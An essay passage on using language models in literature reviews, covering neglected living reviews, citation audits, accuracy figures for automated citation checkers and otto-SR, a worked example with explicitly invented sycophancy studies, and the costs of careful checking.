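*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found 25 such reviews. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates and only four had received more than one. For 16 reviews of treatment or prevention, De Silva and colleagues had a list of 241 eligible trials. The reviewers had assessed 118 of these and listed four more as awaiting assessment. The remaining 119 had over 36,000 participants.

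Authors blamed editorial delays, lost funding, fading commitment and the work of screening search results. They generally thought their conclusions still held, and they may have been right, but readers could not check. Only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode gave readers access to studies found after publication. COVID-19 reviews were not unusually neglected. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* cites a study of 76 living reviews with a median of two versions each.

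Lin and colleagues propose "Dynamic Live Surveys", in which a model does the routine part. Someone sets up a wiki with a defined scope, key questions and a few central references. The model checks for new papers, summarises them within hours and updates a map of the citations between them. Experts correct the categories, compare methods and reconcile conflicting interpretations. As in software development, contributors can work on an alternative version and merge it after review and a vote. The site keeps a record of every edit, credits contributors and archives a citable copy every few months.

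Lin and colleagues report no test of this proposal. A model could do much of the screening for reviewers, but it wouldn't replace lost funding or keep experts interested for years. It might also add overstated summaries faster than anyone could correct them. The edit history is the most promising part, because it would show readers who removed a "may" and when.

### Auditing one claim

To find out whether a widely repeated claim has data behind it, a researcher can follow much the same procedure that Greenberg used for β amyloid:

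1. Write the claim as one sentence, including whom or what it applies to.
2. Search for every paper that might state it, and copy out each statement with its citations.
3. Mark the papers that contain their own data on the claim.
4. Open each cited paper and note whether it supports the claim, weakens it or doesn't address it.
5. Follow each chain of citations back until it reaches data or runs out.
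6. Have a second person repeat part of the work, including all the papers with data.

The second step needs a database search, because following references only finds papers that somebody cited. The third step requires checking whether two papers report the same experiment, and whether references that look like papers are only abstracts. Greenberg found 17 citations, across seven papers, that presented abstracts as full papers. This let claims into the literature without published methods or data.

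A full audit can cover hundreds of papers, but a reader can check one sentence in a survey by opening its references and seeing which ones report data. The fourth step would have shown that Naseem cites a sycophancy study to support a claim about circuits, although the study never looked for them.

An audit can't settle whether a claim is true, and people may keep repeating the claim after the audit is published, as they did with the Hawthorne effect. Preventing amplification is easier. Greenberg points out that it wouldn't occur if authors cited only papers with data when they made a claim.

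### Checking a sentence against its source

The easiest way to find lost qualifications is to compare each sentence of the summary with the passage it cites. The checker looks for differences in certainty, population and test conditions, and for findings that the writer has turned into advice. People can do this well but slowly, so several teams have tried to automate it.

Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, built a system for a competition to sort claims into four groups: supported by the cited paper, overstated, merely on the same topic, or irrelevant. Its average F1 score across the groups was 89.5%, but it scored 76.4% on a stricter measure that also required the right evidence paragraph. The second figure may be slightly too low, because the team forgot to follow a rule that required removing evidence paragraphs from papers the system had labelled irrelevant. In one case,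 the system correctly flagged a claim about "diverse real-world domains" when the source had reported only selected simulations and robot tasks. Li and colleagues trained the system on 2,162 labelled examples from the same competition, so it could do worse on other material.

Ready-made checkers are less reliable. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five of them on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. They also tested the checkers on 208 claims that people had labelled. The table applies three of those results to an imagined survey with 100 citations, 17 of them wrong, which is about the error rate Baethge and Jergas found in medicine.

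| Checker | Supported claims it accepts | Unsupported claims it catches | Wrong citations caught, of 17 | Correct citations flagged, of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 16 | 45 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 16 | 62 |

The lenient checker missed nearly half of the errors. The two strict ones caught almost all of them but flagged so many good citations that a person might as well check every citation. When one of the three checkers flagged a citation, another called it supported 60% to 80% of the time.

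GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But good results on easy errors don't carry over to harder ones. Goo and colleagues set one checker to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using passages that were obviously wrong. It caught 37% when the errors were more realistic, with passages that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Anyone who relies on a checker should first test it on the kinds of errors they expect.

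Some tools instead find a paper to cite for a sentence that needs a citation. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.1% accuracy at this, close to the 69.2% for people. *ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a best strict score of 39% on a harder task, in which the system also had to work out where citations belonged. Its system compares a sentence with a paper's title, abstract and publication details, so it would miss a limitation that appears only in the full text.

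### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

The strongest evidence that models can improve reviews comes from a system called otto-SR. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) reported that in two days otto-SR reproduced and updated the 12 Cochrane reviews mentioned earlier.

The team first compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. When screening 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the eligible articles, while the researchers kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the ineligible ones. When extracting data from studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time, and the researchers were right 79.7% of the time.

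The team then ran otto-SR on the 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 search results. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had found 64, and it typically excluded none by mistake. Some of the extra studies may have been newer, since the system was updating the reviews as well as reproducing them. Two people checked its output, and the updated results were newly statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one.

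A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* omits both the two-day figure and the claim that this represented about 12 work-years. The comparison was never quite fair, because Cochrane's authors also had to frame the questions, choose the rules and interpret the results, and people had to check otto-SR's work.

Smyth and Cunningham say the quality of such fast reviews "must be open to question", but they don't identify any errors in these 12. Outsiders have had trouble looking for errors because the developers had not publicly released the system as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a university librarian's page. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief calls current tools in general "far from ready for mainstream adoption". In Cochrane's own trials, each review took longer with the tools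 than by hand, because both the tools and their users needed so much training. Another objection in the article is that most tools are closed commercial products, so nobody can examine whether they favour one drug company's trials.

Cochrane has not rejected such tools, though. Slides from the National Academies show that it invited proposals, received 48 and ranked a shortlist of nine. It also joined three other review organisations in a statement on responsible use, where Flemyng et al. (2025) warn that misuse could erode methodological standards. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* reports that, under the statement, reviewers are responsible for whatever a tool produces. One specialist complained to the magazine that the statement "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it".

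Models have done worse in other tests. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 rank abstracts for several Cochrane reviews. GPT-5 ranked some of the studies the reviews had included so low that a person would still have had to read every abstract.

In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) tested models on 86 published meta-analyses. Their best search method found 91.7% of the studies the original reviewers had used within its first 200 results. But when GPT-5.4 wrote a report from those 200 titles and abstracts, it listed only 48.4% of the reviewers' studies. Given only the correct studies, it still listed just 48.0%. The best model reached 51.2%, and a workflow that explicitly screened articles before writing did worse than a single prompt.

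The difference in task could explain part of the gap between this result and otto-SR's. A model writing a report may mention only the studies it treats as most important, even when there is no limit on their number. Together, the 12 combinations of model and search method that Xie and colleagues tried listed 75.7% of the studies, so pooling several runs recovers many of the omissions. Asking the model to decide whether to include each document, and to give a reason, would at least make the omissions visible.

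### An alignment question from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether training language models on examples of polite disagreement makes them less sycophantic. The studies in this example are invented and include the two from the opening section.

The researcher first writes a short protocol. Any document that reports its own measurements will count, whether it is a journal article or a forum post. The search will cover an academic index, arXiv, the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and AI companies' research blogs.

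A model runs the search and finds eight documents that state or test the claim. Three are surveys or introductions without data, so it sets them aside. From each of the other five, it extracts the result and the test conditions, and copies the sentences that state the result and its limits.

| Document | Group | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | A | Three small models | Giving in fell from 40% to 25% on factual questions, with no change on opinions |
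| Workshop paper | A | The same three models | Reports the same experiments |
| Follow-up paper | A | One more small model | Fell from 38% to 27% on factual questions |
| Journal article | B | One medium-sized model | Fell from 30% to 24% on factual questions |
| Forum post | C | One much larger model | No change on factual questions |

The model then lists the contrary results separately. These are group C's result and group A's finding that nothing changed on questions of opinion. Group A's finding is easy to overlook because it appears in a paper that supports the claim overall.

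Four of the five documents report a reduction, but the agreement is weaker than that count suggests. Three of the four come from group A, and two of those describe the same experiments. Two groups found a reduction and one didn't. Researchers change employers and share tools, so deciding what counts as an independent group takes judgement. The model should therefore list authors and affiliations for a person to review.

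The summary could then read: "Two groups found that training on disagreement made small and medium-sized models less likely to give in on factual questions. One of these groups found no change on questions of opinion, and a third group found no effect in a much larger model."

Finally, a person compares the extracted entries with the original documents. With five documents, it makes sense to check them all. With hundreds of entries, the person would check every contrary result and a random sample of the rest. A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. If 14% of the entries were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A random sample of 60 would have about the same chance of containing no errors if 5% of the entries were wrong.

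### What the procedure can miss

Checking entries can't reveal a document that the search missed. A search of only the academic index, for example, would have missed group C's post. Margaret Foster, a librarian who specialises in reviews, told The New Republic that AI "gives you false sense that everything has been searched".

One safeguard is to collect a few relevant documents by hand, including forum posts, and see whether the search finds them. Another is to run two separate searches. If one finds 20 relevant documents, the other finds 15, and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15/12 = 25. The searches found 23 between them, so about two are probably missing. This assumes the searches are independent. If neither covers forums, the estimate will be too low.

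A second model used to check the first may miss the same errors. If both treat "reduces" and "may reduce" as equivalent, the check will pass a sentence that a careful reader would correct. Goo and colleagues did not test whether checkers overlook the errors of similar models, but they found that checkers disagreed widely. They argue that a majority vote wouldn't fix this, because only human labels can show which checker is right. Switching to another company's model would probably help less than giving the checker only the claim and the source and requiring it to quote the passage that most limits the claim. A person can then read the quotation instead of relying on a verdict.

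### Cost and when to skip it

Using a model for this work costs little. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 used about 95,000 tokens to write a report from 200 abstracts, and an agent that searched repeatedly used about 229,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the first would cost about $1 and the second about $2.30. Reading 40 full papers of 15,000 tokens each would add $6.

A person's time costs far more. Checking 20 entries at ten minutes each takes over three hours, and writing the protocol and testing the search could easily fill the rest of a working day. That is still much less than the 10 to 14 months that The New Republic gives for a typical medical review. Keeping the answer current takes more time. In one set of pilot living reviews, authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month.

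Spending a day checking a summary often isn't worthwhile. A quick summary is fine for learning a field's vocabulary or deciding which five papers to read first, because the reader will soon catch any mistakes by reading the papers. It is also fine when testing an idea takes less effort than checking the literature. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's project, for instance, when a survey led the agents to a poor method, they wasted only a short training run.

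The full procedure makes sense when a mistake would have serious consequences or be hard to notice, such as when a funder is choosing a year-long project or a company is deciding whether a model is safe to release. It also makes sense for any summary intended for publication, since others may repeat its errors.
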